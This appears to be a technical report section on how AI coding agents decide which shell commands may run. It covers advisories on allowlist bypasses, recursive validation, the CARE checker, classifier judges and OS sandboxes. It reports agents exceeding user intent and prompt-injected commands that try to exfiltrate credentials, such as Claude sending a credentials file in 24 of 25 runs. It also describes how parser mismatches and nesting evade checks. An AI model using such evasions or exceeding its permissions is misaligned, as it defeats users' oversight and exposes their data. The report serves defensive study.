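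*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 OpenClaw advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026, and places 77 of them in the part of the harness that decides which commands may run. It traces these 77 to a single assumption, that the harness can identify a command by analysing its text. The assumption could fail when a command continued over two lines, used an abbreviated option, or called a program that contains many smaller tools under one name. These methods were independent, so a patch for one did not fix the others.

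The following table lists the flaws for which there is a numbered fix, along with the two in Roo Code that will remain open.

| Product and flaw | Advisory published | Affected versions | Fixed in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-55284 | 18 August 2025 | Before 1.0.4 | 1.0.4 | GitLab |
| Roo Code, CVE-2025-58374 | 6 September 2025 | 3.25.23 and earlier | 3.26.0 | OSV |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-64755 | 20 November 2025 | Before 2.0.31 | 2.0.31 | GitLab |
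| Claude Code, CVE-2025-66032 | 3 December 2025 | Before 1.0.93 | 1.0.93 | GitLab |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-24887 | 3 February 2026 | Before 2.0.72 | 2.0.72 | MITRE |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-25723 | 6 February 2026 | Before 2.0.55 | 2.0.55 | GitLab |
| zeptoclaw, GHSA-5wp8-q9mx-8jx8 | 5 March 2026 | Before 0.6.2 | 0.6.2 | GitLab |
| Copilot CLI, CVE-2026-29783 | March 2026 | 0.0.422 and earlier | 0.0.423 | NVD |
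| Flowise, CVE-2026-40933 | 21 April 2026 | Before 3.1.0 | 3.1.0 | MITRE |
| OpenClaw, GHSA-mhq8-78pj-5j79 | 2 July 2026 | Before 2026.5.18 | 2026.5.18 | GitLab |
| Roo Code, CVE-2026-63108 | July 2026 | Up to 3.54.0, the last release | No fix | NVD |
| Flowise, CVE-2026-73601 | 13 August 2026 | Before 3.1.3 | 3.1.3 | OSV |
| Mistral Vibe, CVE-2026-67623 | August 2026 | Before 2.23.3 | 2.23.3 | NVD |
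| Mistral Vibe, CVE-2026-109429 | October 2026 | Before 2.25.4 | 2.25.4 | Cornelißen |
| Roo Code, CVE-2026-110202 | October 2026 | Up to 3.54.0, the last release | No fix | Cornelißen |

### Exploitation and disclosure

None of the Claude Code or zeptoclaw advisories reports an attack on a real user. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rates many CVE records as "none", "poc" for a public proof of concept, or "active" for attacks under way. It rated the find flaw in MITRE's record "none" and the first Flowise flaw "poc". CISA entered the find rating 29 minutes after the record appeared and the Flowise rating about sixteen hours after its record did. Neither record has a later rating, so the ratings are almost no evidence of whether attacks occurred in the following months.

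Attacks of this kind would also be hard to notice because, as Suwansathit and colleagues point out, a command that results from prompt injection reaches the harness in the same form as one the user wanted. They do document real malware aimed at OpenClaw users. It came as a skill, a package of instructions for the agent, which supposedly fetched financial data. The skill included directions for users to first install another program, which was malicious. The attack did not have to get past the allowlist, because it relied on users running the program themselves.

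Severity scores estimate how much damage a flaw could do and how easily, given assumptions about the setting. They are not evidence that attacks have occurred. zeptoclaw's advisory has the maximum score of 10, based on the assumption that an attack requires no action by the victim. The two sed advisories for Claude Code have scores of 8.8, based on the assumption that the user must take some action.

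The number of advisories is just as poor a guide to which product is safer, because an agent that nobody has examined closely would have a much shorter list. OpenClaw gained more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, within weeks of becoming widely known, and many researchers began to examine it. Between February and April 2026, the number of known flaws in its command policy rose from 46 to 77, but their share of all OpenClaw advisories fell from 24% to 16% because researchers had found even more flaws in other parts of the system.

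Vendors also disagree about what deserves an advisory. Anthropic has published several for commands that got past its confirmation prompt, although it doesn't present its deny and ask rules as a security boundary. OpenCode regards its permission system as a feature of the user interface, and a vendor with that view may see no reason to announce that a command got past it. According to Poireault (2026), in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, researchers at Pillar Security said in October 2026 that OpenCode had silently fixed a critical remote code execution flaw, leaving users of older versions unaware of the risk. Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, reports that the makers of Cursor, another coding agent, took three days to fix a flaw that let a project run commands before the user had chosen to trust it,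 then closed the report as "informative". Vendors generally use that label for reports they don't treat as vulnerabilities.

Publication dates can also mislead. The Claude Code advisory of December 2025 concerns an older version than the sed advisory of November. Mistral released its fix for Vibe on 12 September, a month before the October advisory. Anthropic waited three months to publish an advisory after fixing its Python toolkit for building agents, which had passed a session identifier to Claude Code without checking it. A crafted identifier could be treated as an option and lead to arbitrary commands (argument injection), but only in applications that accepted identifiers from outsiders. Cornelißen dates the fix to 17 July 2026 and the advisory to 16 October. Such a delay gives people time to update before attackers learn of the flaw, but anyone who updates by hand cannot tell that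 the new version is urgent.

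## The case for checking the inner command

In most of the failures involving embedded interpreters, the harness approved an outer command after missing or misreading the instructions inside it. The direct remedy is recursive validation, which means finding every command or program inside a command and applying the permission rules to each. A harness that does this can allow a search that runs grep on each file it finds and still block one that runs something else.

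Without recursive validation, a harness can either trust `find` by name, which permits too much, or prompt whenever `find` has a nested command, which interrupts people over harmless searches. People who face too many prompts write broader rules. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for Bash by June 2026, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python or Node, which Anthropic regards as practically equivalent to permitting any shell command. If harmless nested commands ran without a prompt, users would have less reason to write such broad rules.

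Recursive validation also gives a specific reason for each decision. It can report that a search is acceptable but that one option of the nested program is not. The user can then decide about that option alone, and the agent can rewrite it and keep the rest of the command.

Most importantly, the check happens before the command has any effect. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested YoloFS, which instead runs each command on a staging copy of the files, then shows the agent what changed so that it can reverse any damage. On 682 tasks in which a careless agent would do harm, 21.2% ended harmfully with YoloFS, against 19.7% with no approval system. The difference is small enough to be chance, but YoloFS did not help. Wu and colleagues explain that nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it somewhere.

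### The procedure

A full recursive validator works through a proposed command in six steps:

1. Parse the line using the shell's grammar and list every command in it, including those in pipes, loops and command substitutions.
2. Remove known wrappers, such as timeout, and continue with the command they run.
3. Look up the program in a table of its subcommands and options, which also records whether each argument holds plain data, a file name, a nested command or code.
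4. If an argument is a nested command, apply the procedure to that command.
5. If an argument is code in another language, such as awk or SQL, pass it to a checker written for that language.
6. Ask the user if the line does not parse, if the table lacks the program or option, if there is no checker for the language, or if the nesting goes beyond a fixed depth.

The validator approves the line only if every part passes. In symbols, the verdict on a command *c* is

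*V*(*c*) = *R*(*c*) ∧ *V*(*n*₁) ∧ … ∧ *V*(*n*ₖ) ∧ *L*₁(*p*₁) ∧ … ∧ *L*ₘ(*p*ₘ)

where *R* tests the outer program and its options against the rules, *n*₁ to *n*ₖ are the nested commands, *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the inner programs, and each *L* is the checker for that program's language. The symbol ∧ means "and". A rule that looks only at a command's name keeps part of *R* and drops everything after it.

Step 4 takes two forms. The find command receives its nested command as separate words, so the validator can go straight to removing wrappers. A shell that takes a whole command line as one argument will parse that text again, using its own rules for quotation marks and variables, so the validator has to return to step 1. A validator that confuses the two forms creates a parser mismatch.

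### A search that runs grep

safe-chains is a command checker that runs as a Claude Code permission hook. safe-chains' *How It Works* works through a line that looks for unfinished work in a Rust project. It begins:

`find src -name "*.rs" -exec grep -l "TODO" {} \;`

This part finds every Rust file under src and runs grep on each, printing the names of the files that contain "TODO". The rest of the line pipes those names to sort and then to a loop, which prints each name as a heading followed by the matching lines.

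safe-chains splits the line at the pipes. In the first segment it accepts find's search conditions, and the -exec action makes it extract `grep -l "TODO" {}` and check that as a command in its own right. grep is on the list of known programs and -l is one of its allowed options, so the nested command passes. The plain sort passes too. The loop is a compound command, so safe-chains parses it again and checks the three commands inside: read, echo and a second grep. All of them pass, and the whole line runs without a prompt.

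When safe-chains checks grep, the braces stand for file names that are not yet known. This is safe in this command because the search starts at src, so every name begins with "src/" and grep cannot parse any of them as an option. A validator needs a reason like this for every placeholder it accepts.

If safe-chains did not recognise the nested command, the hook would leave the decision to Claude Code's usual rules and prompts. The user is therefore asked about a program that is missing from the list of known programs. safe-chains' *Security* says that the checker similarly extracts and validates the inner command in command substitutions and in shells that receive a command line as an argument. It never approves eval or source when they would run arbitrary commands. It also rejects options it doesn't recognise, so it allows a simple sed substitution but not the option that edits a file in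 place.

The developers test every command in the table to check that it rejects unknown options. They can also attach examples with required verdicts, so that a later change that alters a verdict fails the test. They acknowledge that safe-chains is not a sandbox, and that a command that only reads can still read a private key and pass its contents to the company that runs the model. They recommend a separate hook to block access to folders that hold such keys. They also warn that if a user has written a broad rule permitting bash, safe-chains will apply it without examining the inner command.

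### What makes a recursive check sound

A validator is sound if it never approves a line that would run something the rules forbid. This depends on three conditions.

The validator must parse every layer the same way as the program that receives it, which OpenClaw's check for env failed to do. Each program reads options in its own way, so parsing Bash correctly is not enough.

The table must mark every argument that can hold a command or code. OpenClaw missed one in `sort`. The table must also mark instructions that come from a file, such as the scripts that `npm install` runs, and a validator must either read them or ask for approval.

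Each inner checker must be sound. A checker doesn't have to understand all of awk, which makes this easier. It could accept only programs that select columns, do arithmetic and print to the screen. It would send any other program to the user for approval. Claude Code's sed flaws arose in a check of this type, so even a small subset of a language needs careful parsing.

If all three conditions hold, soundness follows by induction on the depth of nesting. A command with nothing nested inside it does only what its program and options allow, which the table records correctly. Suppose the validator is right about every command up to some depth. A command one layer deeper consists of an outer program, which the table describes correctly, and inner parts, all of which the validator has found and judged correctly, so the validator is right about that command too. The argument also assumes that nothing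 changes between the check and the execution. Sudo's developers had to limit the opportunity for such changes in their own version of this check.

The proof is useful because it turns a vague worry about nesting into separate questions about individual programs. A developer can answer those questions for find and grep and have the validator prompt the user about the rest, though it's unclear whether anyone could answer them for every installed program. Prompting for unknown cases protects against a missing entry in the validator's table but not a wrong one. If a developer marks an argument as plain data when it can hold code, the validator will approve it without prompting, and a test that compares the validator with its own table will still pass.

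### Continue's evaluator

Continue, an open-source coding agent, normalises a command before checking it. The security company Adversa AI compared Continue with ten other open-source agents. *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents* (Paganini, 2026) describes five components that Continue applies in order.

Continue first splits the command into tokens with the shell-quote library. This removes quotation marks that Bash would also remove, so later steps compare the words Bash will use rather than the raw text. Next, it requires permission for any command containing variables that the shell would expand, because their values could change the command's meaning. It then evaluates command substitutions recursively, and the verdict on the inner command limits the verdict on the outer one. After that, it asks for permission if a pipe ends in a shell, which would run whatever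 text it received. Finally, it always refuses commands that match a list of plainly destructive ones.

Adversa tried 21 disguised commands on Continue, and none ran without restriction. Continue also blocked all 12 undisguised destructive commands. The test was small and used types of disguise that Adversa had already identified, so it shows that the design handles known problems. Two gaps remained: some substitutions inside quoted arguments, and the many ordinary programs that become destructive with particular options. The second is the table problem again, because closing it would require knowing each program's options. Adversa estimates that an experienced engineer could reproduce Continue's design in two days, which is little work for the protection it gives.

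Much of that protection consists of asking the user. Continue's command-line version has an automatic mode that runs commands the editor version would ask about, so only the list of forbidden commands can stop them. According to VulnCheck's *Continue CLI through 1.5.47 Incomplete Destructive Command Denylist*, that list is incomplete and the evaluator can parse a line differently from the shell, so an unattended run could destroy the user's data. When no user is available to approve a command, the harness should refuse to run it.

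### CARE's three stages

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of a command checker. CARE estimates how dangerous a command is, whereas safe-chains checks whether each part is on an allowlist. CARE shares its first steps with recursive validation and works in three stages.

The first stage, canonicalization, rewrites the command in a standard form without running anything. It removes shell wrappers, normalises quotation marks and decodes some disguised text, up to fixed limits. CARE also keeps the original command so later stages can examine both versions.

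The second stage, attribution, parses the result into a syntax tree and gives it four scores between 0 and 1. The structural score rises with features such as a pipe into an interpreter. The semantic score depends on the type of program and its options, and the path score on which files the command touches and whether it reads or writes them. The pattern score comes from 139 rules, most of them based on GTFOBins or on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. CARE then combines the four:

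score = 0.3 × semantic + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structural

CARE provisionally allows a command that scores below 0.15, denies one that scores 0.35 or more, and marks anything in between as a warning. If the command does not parse and contains a high-risk word, CARE denies it outright.

The third stage, resolution, deals with the warnings. CARE immediately denies those with strong enough evidence, such as access to a file of secrets. It sends the others to a language model, which is told to deny when uncertain. In Liu and colleagues' example, a developer uses rsync to copy a finished build to another machine. The command has a semantic score of 0.40, a pattern score of 0.75 and zeros for the other two, so its total is 0.345, just short of a denial. The model judged the copy to be routine, and CARE let it run.

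A program missing from CARE's vocabulary gets a semantic score of 0.35, which adds only 0.105 to the total after weighting. CARE therefore allows the program unless another signal raises the score, whereas a recursive validator would prompt for approval.

### How well CARE performed

Liu and colleagues assembled 1,862 commands, used 1,313 to tune CARE, and kept 549 for the main test. They put commands built from the same template on the same side of the split to keep near-copies of the tuning commands out of the test. The test set had 220 dangerous commands, mostly from two public collections of attacks, and 329 safe ones, mostly from NL2Bash, a collection of ordinary Bash commands. They compared two versions of CARE with nine other guards and with no guard at all. The nine included pattern-matching rules, general safety models and language models asked to judge each command. Two of the nine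 were the researchers' own approximations of published designs.

Full CARE caught 167 of the 220 dangerous commands (75.91%) and blocked 3 of the 329 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 0.91%. Of its 170 blocks, 167 were correct. Its F1 score was 85.64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of dangerous commands that a guard catches and the share of its blocks that are correct, so it is high only when both are high. The average check took 2.32 milliseconds on a server with four high-end graphics processors.

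The table compares CARE with four of the other guards. Realised harm is the share of commands that the guard allowed and that then ran successfully in an isolated container. This figure comes from a separate test, RedCode-gen, in which a language model wrote 600 commands in response to requests for attacks.

| Guard | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked | F1 | Average time | Realised harm |
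|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 ms | 74.83% |
| 22 text patterns (Regex) | 17.27% | 0% | 29.46% | 0.01 ms | 72.67% |
| OpenClaw4Layer, a rule-based guard | 57.27% | 0.30% | 72.62% | 0.02 ms | 55.50% |
| LLMJudge, a model that reads every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 73.09% | 45.90 ms | 51.33% |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety model | 82.27% | 45.90% | 65.58% | 17.25 ms | 26.33% |
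| CARE without the third stage | 75.91% | 1.82% | 84.99% | 0.34 ms | 37.33% |
| Full CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 85.64% | 2.32 ms | 52.50% |

CARE's best figures come from different versions. The version that cut realised harm to 37.33% does not use a model and blocks every command that gets a warning. Full CARE reduced realised harm only to 52.50%, because its model approved some of the commands that the earlier stages had flagged. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model approved them because it had also written the attacks. On the main test, adding the model prevented three safe commands from being blocked, too few to rule out chance.

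On 300 harmless tasks, full CARE blocked one command, and the completion rate was 57.00%, compared with 57.33% without a guard. This supports the claim that a checker can examine commands closely without disrupting ordinary work. But CARE missed about a quarter of the dangerous commands. If 1% of an agent's commands were dangerous, Liu and colleagues calculate that in every 10,000 commands, CARE would stop 76 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 90 safe ones.

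CARE caught most dangerous commands that were wrapped in other commands. Liu and colleagues disguised 50 dangerous commands in five ways each, and full CARE caught 98% of those hidden in wrappers, 92% of those nested in command substitutions, and 84% of those disguised with text encoding. In another test, they rewrapped 65 dangerous Bash commands for other shells. CARE caught all of them for two shells and 85% for BusyBox, a program that combines many small Unix tools. It caught 89% of the Bash originals, and the parser failed on the other 11%. Liu and colleagues write that CARE denies commands it fails to parse when they contain a high-risk word, which is hard to reconcile with a detection rate that doesn't count any of them as caught.

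CARE's results were less encouraging on the test most relevant to embedded interpreters. Liu and colleagues used 69 GTFOBins entries for programs they had set aside while writing CARE's GTFOBins rules. Many GTFOBins entries depend on a program's ability to run other commands. CARE's F1 was 68.91% with 13.04% false positives, which works out to 41 of the 69 entries caught and 9 of 69 safe commands blocked. LLMJudge caught 61 entries but blocked 16 of the safe commands. However, CARE's semantic score includes special checks for some of the tested programs, such as awk and find.

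### Judgement by a language model

A model judge is a language model that decides whether a command may run. It needs no table and can read awk, SQL or jq without a separate checker for each, so it is an obvious candidate for step 5 of the procedure. Claude Code uses one in auto mode, which Anthropic now describes as the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a process in which permission rules apply first, except that auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, including wildcard rules for Python and similar interpreters. Edits inside the project go ahead without review. Shell commands that no remaining rule settles go to the judge, which Anthropic calls a classifier. It first gives a one-word answer, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same information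 again, reasoning at length before deciding. Claude receives the reason for a block and can try something else. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic instructs the classifier to evaluate a command's real effect, not just its wrapper. If Claude writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or the output of its tools. Leaving out the explanations keeps Claude from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and leaving out tool output keeps injected text in files and web pages from reaching it. The drawback is that the classifier may lack information about what an existing script contains.

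In Anthropic's first published tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The one-word stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but blocked 8.5% of the 10,000 actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to, so better parsing of the command would not have helped.

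Anthropic published newer figures in August 2026. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and changed one approval prompt in each session to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than usual about the consequences, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

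In separate tests with artificial attacks, the safety company Apollo Research helped Anthropic reduce the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7%. A third company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and every attempt failed. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without it.

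Independent tests have been less favourable. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises one with 128 scenarios, which varied how clearly the user stated the task and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked and stopped 19.8% of acceptable ones. Some harmful actions never reached the classifier, but it still missed 70.3% of those that did. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous and the test used an older Claude model, so these are not error rates for everyday work, but they show how much published figures depend on the choice of cases.

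Wu and colleagues tested permission checkers on commands that run a script or program containing the harmful step. For example, `make clean` deletes temporary files in one project but could delete the source code in another, depending on a file that the command line doesn't show. They built 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless one that had the same request and command. The agent did harm in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks without a guard, in 69.6% with CARE, and in 62.7% with auto mode, which they ran with an OpenAI model as the classifier. Both guards did somewhat better on a broader set of 682 tasks, reducing the rate of harm from 19.7% to about 15%.

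Checking that file too reduces harm, but the model still blocks many harmless twins. When Wu and colleagues gave a model the conversation and the command, harm fell to 17.6%, but the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When they also had it predict the command's effects from the files the command referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, and it blocked just as many twins.

Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, first runs the command in a container without network access, records what it does, and gives a model a short report before keeping or discarding the result. The harm rate was 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the twins. The check still comes before any lasting change, but it depends on the container to confine the command, and they did not test programs that detect the container or delay their harm.

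## The case for operating-system sandboxes

Caper relies on a container to keep a command from doing lasting harm during its trial run. Limits of this kind can also be the main defence, without anyone judging whether the command is safe. To open a file, start another program or connect to a server, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox determines which of these requests the kernel refuses.

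A command checker has to predict an operation from text. In Chen and Lin's terms, it evaluates *r*(*c*, *a*), which may not reveal enough about *o*. The kernel doesn't need to predict the operation because it handles each step as it happens. By then the shell has expanded its variables and awk has interpreted its program, so a parser mismatch makes no difference. The kernel applies the same limit to a write outside the project whether it comes from awk, a script that `npm install` runs or an uncatalogued program. Whoever writes the policy must know which folders and servers the task needs, but doesn't need to know awk.

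A sandbox also works when the request looks legitimate. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026, in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included an instruction to send a file of cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect, because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the transfer. The exercise shows a gap that a better model judge might not close, though repeating one prompt doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in general.

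### How the kernel limits a command

On Linux, processes can have different views of the file tree, called mount namespaces. Claude Code and Codex both use a tool called bubblewrap to build a new view for a command. According to Arch Linux's *bwrap*, bubblewrap starts with an empty file tree in memory that is invisible to the rest of the machine. The caller then adds the files the command needs. For a coding agent, these might be the system's programs, which the command can only read, and the project folder, which it can also change. If the caller leaves a folder out, programs in the sandbox have no path to it. The in-memory tree disappears when the last process exits.

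bubblewrap can create other namespaces too. A new process namespace hides the machine's other processes, and a new network namespace starts without the machine's network connections.

Landlock, another Linux feature, leaves the file tree alone and attaches rules to the process. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, explains how a program can restrict itself without administrator rights:

1. The program creates a ruleset listing the kinds of access it wants to control, such as writing files or opening TCP connections. The kernel will deny all of these unless a rule permits them.
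2. It adds rules, each naming a folder or a network port, for example, and the access permitted there.
3. It gives up the ability to gain extra privileges by starting a more powerful program.
4. It applies the ruleset to itself.

Salaün's example permits reading and running anything under /usr, and looking up internet addresses. The kernel blocks every other file or network action that the ruleset controls.

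A process can later apply more rulesets, and each one adds a layer. The process can perform only the actions that every layer permits, so an extra layer can remove access but never restore it. The process also can't remove a layer. Ordinary file permissions still apply.

The restrictions Landlock can enforce depend on the kernel version. The earliest versions had no network rules, and Salaün's sample code drops any restriction the running kernel doesn't support. This lets the program run on older kernels, but the same policy may restrict less there.

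The third Linux mechanism, seccomp, filters system calls by type. Claude Code uses it to block the creation of Unix sockets, which are channels between programs on the same machine. The filter can't distinguish between individual sockets, so Linux users can permit only all Unix sockets or none. On macOS, users can permit individual ones. OpenAI says Codex combines bubblewrap with seccomp by default on Linux.

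macOS has its own built-in sandbox, Seatbelt. Codex starts each command with a Seatbelt profile that matches the user's chosen mode, and the system checks the command's actions against that profile. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate package that can wrap a whole program, uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. It blocks writes to files such as git hooks, which could otherwise run code later. Anthropic notes a difference between the two systems. Seatbelt checks these prohibitions at the moment of each write, so they also cover projects the agent creates during the session. On Linux, the runtime compiles its list once, at launch, and misses anything created afterwards.

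None of these mechanisms filters websites by name. Landlock's network rules, for example, apply to ports, and most websites use the same one. Agent developers therefore add a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic. The sandboxed command has no direct route to the internet, so it must connect through the proxy, which checks the name of the requested host against a list of permitted domains. Anthropic explains that a program that does not use the proxy cannot connect to outside hosts.

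Codex has an optional proxy whose deny rules always override its allow rules. By default, the proxy also refuses hostnames that resolve to private addresses, which makes it harder to reach services on the user's own network through a permitted hostname. OpenAI warns that this check reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Proxies can also have bugs. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes one that left the network open when the policy listed no permitted domains.

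### What child processes inherit

When awk starts another program, the system creates a child process, which inherits its parent's limits. Salaün states that once a thread restricts itself with Landlock, the policy applies to every descendant. Child processes also inherit seccomp filters and start in their parent's namespaces.

Let *A*(*p*) be the set of actions the sandbox permits to process *p*. If *p*₀ starts *p*₁, which starts *p*₂, and so on, then

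*A*(*p*ₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ *A*(*p*₁) ⊆ *A*(*p*₀)

The kernel applies the same limits at any depth, so no process in the chain can do more than the first. OpenClaw, by contrast, failed to detect a shell behind too many wrappers. The argument for sandboxes is an induction on depth, like the one for recursive validation, but it doesn't require a correct table entry for every program in the chain.

Restricted shells don't pass their limits on to the programs they start, so an administrator has to examine each permitted program. In an operating-system sandbox, child processes inherit the limits, so the administrator can permit a program without knowing what else it might start.

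Inherited restrictions would fail if a child process could gain new privileges. Some programs on Unix-like systems, including sudo, run with their owner's permissions instead of the caller's. Landlock therefore requires an ordinary process to give up the ability to gain privileges this way. Salaün warns that a privileged program started inside a sandbox could otherwise become a confused deputy, because it would run with extra authority under restrictions its developers hadn't expected.

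The limits also apply only to descendants. A service already running outside the sandbox keeps its own permissions, so a sandboxed program might use it to do something the program can't do itself. This is a good reason to block Unix sockets, which many such services use. Landlock can also stop a process from sending signals or connecting to certain sockets outside its own sandbox and any nested within it.

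### An awk command in the sandbox

Suppose a user has turned on Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, kept the default limits and added one rule that blocks reading the cloud credentials folder. The agent proposes an awk command to add up a column in a project file. Because of a prompt injection, the awk program also starts a second program. Nobody has parsed the awk code, and Claude Code runs the command without asking the user because it approves sandboxed commands by default.

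awk opens the data file, which the policy permits because reading is allowed. It then starts the second program. The policy makes no decision about this step, since it limits what processes can reach and not which programs they start. The second program inherits awk's limits.

The program first tries to read a credentials file. The policy restricts reads by location, and the file is in a folder the user has blocked, so the read fails. Without that extra rule, the read would have succeeded, because the default policy permits reads outside the project.

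Next, the program tries to write to a file in the user's home directory. The policy again decides by location, and the write fails because the file is outside the project. A write to the project's source code would have succeeded.

Finally, the program tries to contact a server. A direct connection fails, so the program has to go through the proxy, which checks the hostname against a list of allowed hosts. This server isn't on the list, so Claude Code asks the user whether to permit it. A person adding up a column can judge an unexpected hostname more easily than a dense line of awk. An organisation can instead have Claude Code block unlisted hosts without asking.

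None of these decisions depended on awk's syntax or the second program's name, so they would have been the same for any other program making the same attempts.

### Default settings in Codex and Claude Code

Codex sandboxes local commands by default. As of June 2026, these commands can write in the working directory and in temporary folders such as /tmp, and they have no network access. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that tools such as git, package managers and test runners run under the same limits. Codex also keeps three project folders read-only, including `.codex` and `.git`, which holds the project's history and hooks. OpenAI doesn't explain the choice, but Anthropic says its runtime has similar restrictions because a command that can change an agent's configuration could leave behind instructions that run outside the sandbox in the next session.

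Codex's recommended mode for folders without version control is read-only, which requires the user's approval before Codex runs commands or makes edits. This is sensible because the user may have no way to undo a bad change.

Codex users have to set up some protections themselves. If they turn on network access, commands can connect to any server unless they also turn on the proxy, which is off by default. They need a separate setting to stop commands from reading particular files, such as those that hold passwords. Users can turn the sandbox off entirely, but an organisation can forbid this. The configuration OpenAI publishes from its own use of Codex permits only the two sandboxed modes.

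In Claude Code, the sandbox is off by default, and users turn it on with the `/sandbox` command. Until they do, the permission rules are the only layer of protection, as course slides from UT Austin point out. With the sandbox on, commands can read files, but they can write only inside the project and connect only to permitted domains. They run without a prompt unless a rule requires approval for a specific command. Codex has the better default for embedded interpreters, because people who don't know that awk can start other programs need a sandbox most and have little reason to look for the setting.

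Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. It doesn't cover hooks, the built-in tools for reading and editing files, or tool servers connected through the Model Context Protocol. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says the most common mistake is assuming the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. It recommends permission rules for any path Claude should never touch, partly because users can add exceptions to the sandbox's reading rules but can't override a prohibition set by an administrator.

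When the sandbox is on, Anthropic's software also merges the paths and domains from the permission rules into the sandbox's configuration. The operating system then applies a rule against reading a file to every sandboxed command, including the Python scripts that the rule alone would miss. The user writes only one rule, and its enforcement no longer depends on how the command is written.

### Commands that can't run in the sandbox

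Some legitimate commands need more access than the sandbox gives them. Installing packages, for example, usually requires the network. When a command needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits, Codex asks the user for approval. Users can assign these decisions to a second AI agent, which reviews only the requests that need approval. If the review fails or times out, the command doesn't run. If the user has turned off approval prompts, Codex does what it can inside the sandbox.

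By default, Claude Code lets the model ask to run a command outside the sandbox. Users can also list commands that should always run outside it, and Anthropic's sample configuration lists Docker. The usual permission rules still apply to these commands. An administrator can disable the model's requests, so that only listed commands are exempt from the sandbox.

Exempting a command from the sandbox brings back the problem the sandbox was meant to solve. If a user exempts a command with an embedded interpreter and also has a broad rule allowing it, neither the sandbox nor the permission check limits the program the interpreter runs. Codex's allow rules can have the same effect. Such exemptions are safer when they cover only specific commands.

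If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default displays a one-line warning and runs commands without the sandbox. This keeps the agent usable, but a user who wrote broad allow rules while counting on the sandbox would lose that protection and could miss the warning. A setting makes Claude Code exit instead, which is safer for anyone who relies on the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox works in Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 but not on native Windows. Codex has its own sandbox for Windows.

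On Linux, Codex uses bubblewrap if it is installed. Otherwise it tries a bundled helper, which needs permission to create a user namespace. Some distributions restrict that permission. Codex warns the user at startup if bubblewrap is missing or the helper can't create the namespace. The sandbox may also fail inside a Docker container that blocks the necessary kernel features. In that case, OpenAI advises configuring the container to provide the isolation and turning off Codex's sandbox.

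### Containers and virtual machines

Containers are much like the sandboxes on a user's own machine, and Arch Linux's manual describes bubblewrap as a "container setup utility". The main difference is that a process sandbox usually exposes the machine's own programs and many of its files, while a container normally has a separate file tree with its own programs. Both use the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a program escape from either.

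gVisor reduces this risk by intercepting a container's system calls and handling most of them itself, so that few reach the host's kernel. A virtual machine goes further and runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. A flaw in that inner kernel doesn't directly compromise the host, but the host still runs the hypervisor, the software that manages the virtual machine, and that can have flaws too. For this reason, Anthropic cautions that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor.

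| Type of isolation | Kernel | Files | Agent product that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Shared with the host | The host's own files, within the limits of the policy | Codex on a user's machine; Claude Code, if turned on |
| Container | Shared with the host | A separate file tree and any folders the user adds | Codex cloud |
| Container with gVisor | Shared with the host, but gVisor handles most system calls | A separate file tree and any folders the user adds | Code execution in claude.ai |
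| Virtual machine | Its own | A separate disk and any folders the user adds | Claude Cowork; Claude Code cloud sessions |

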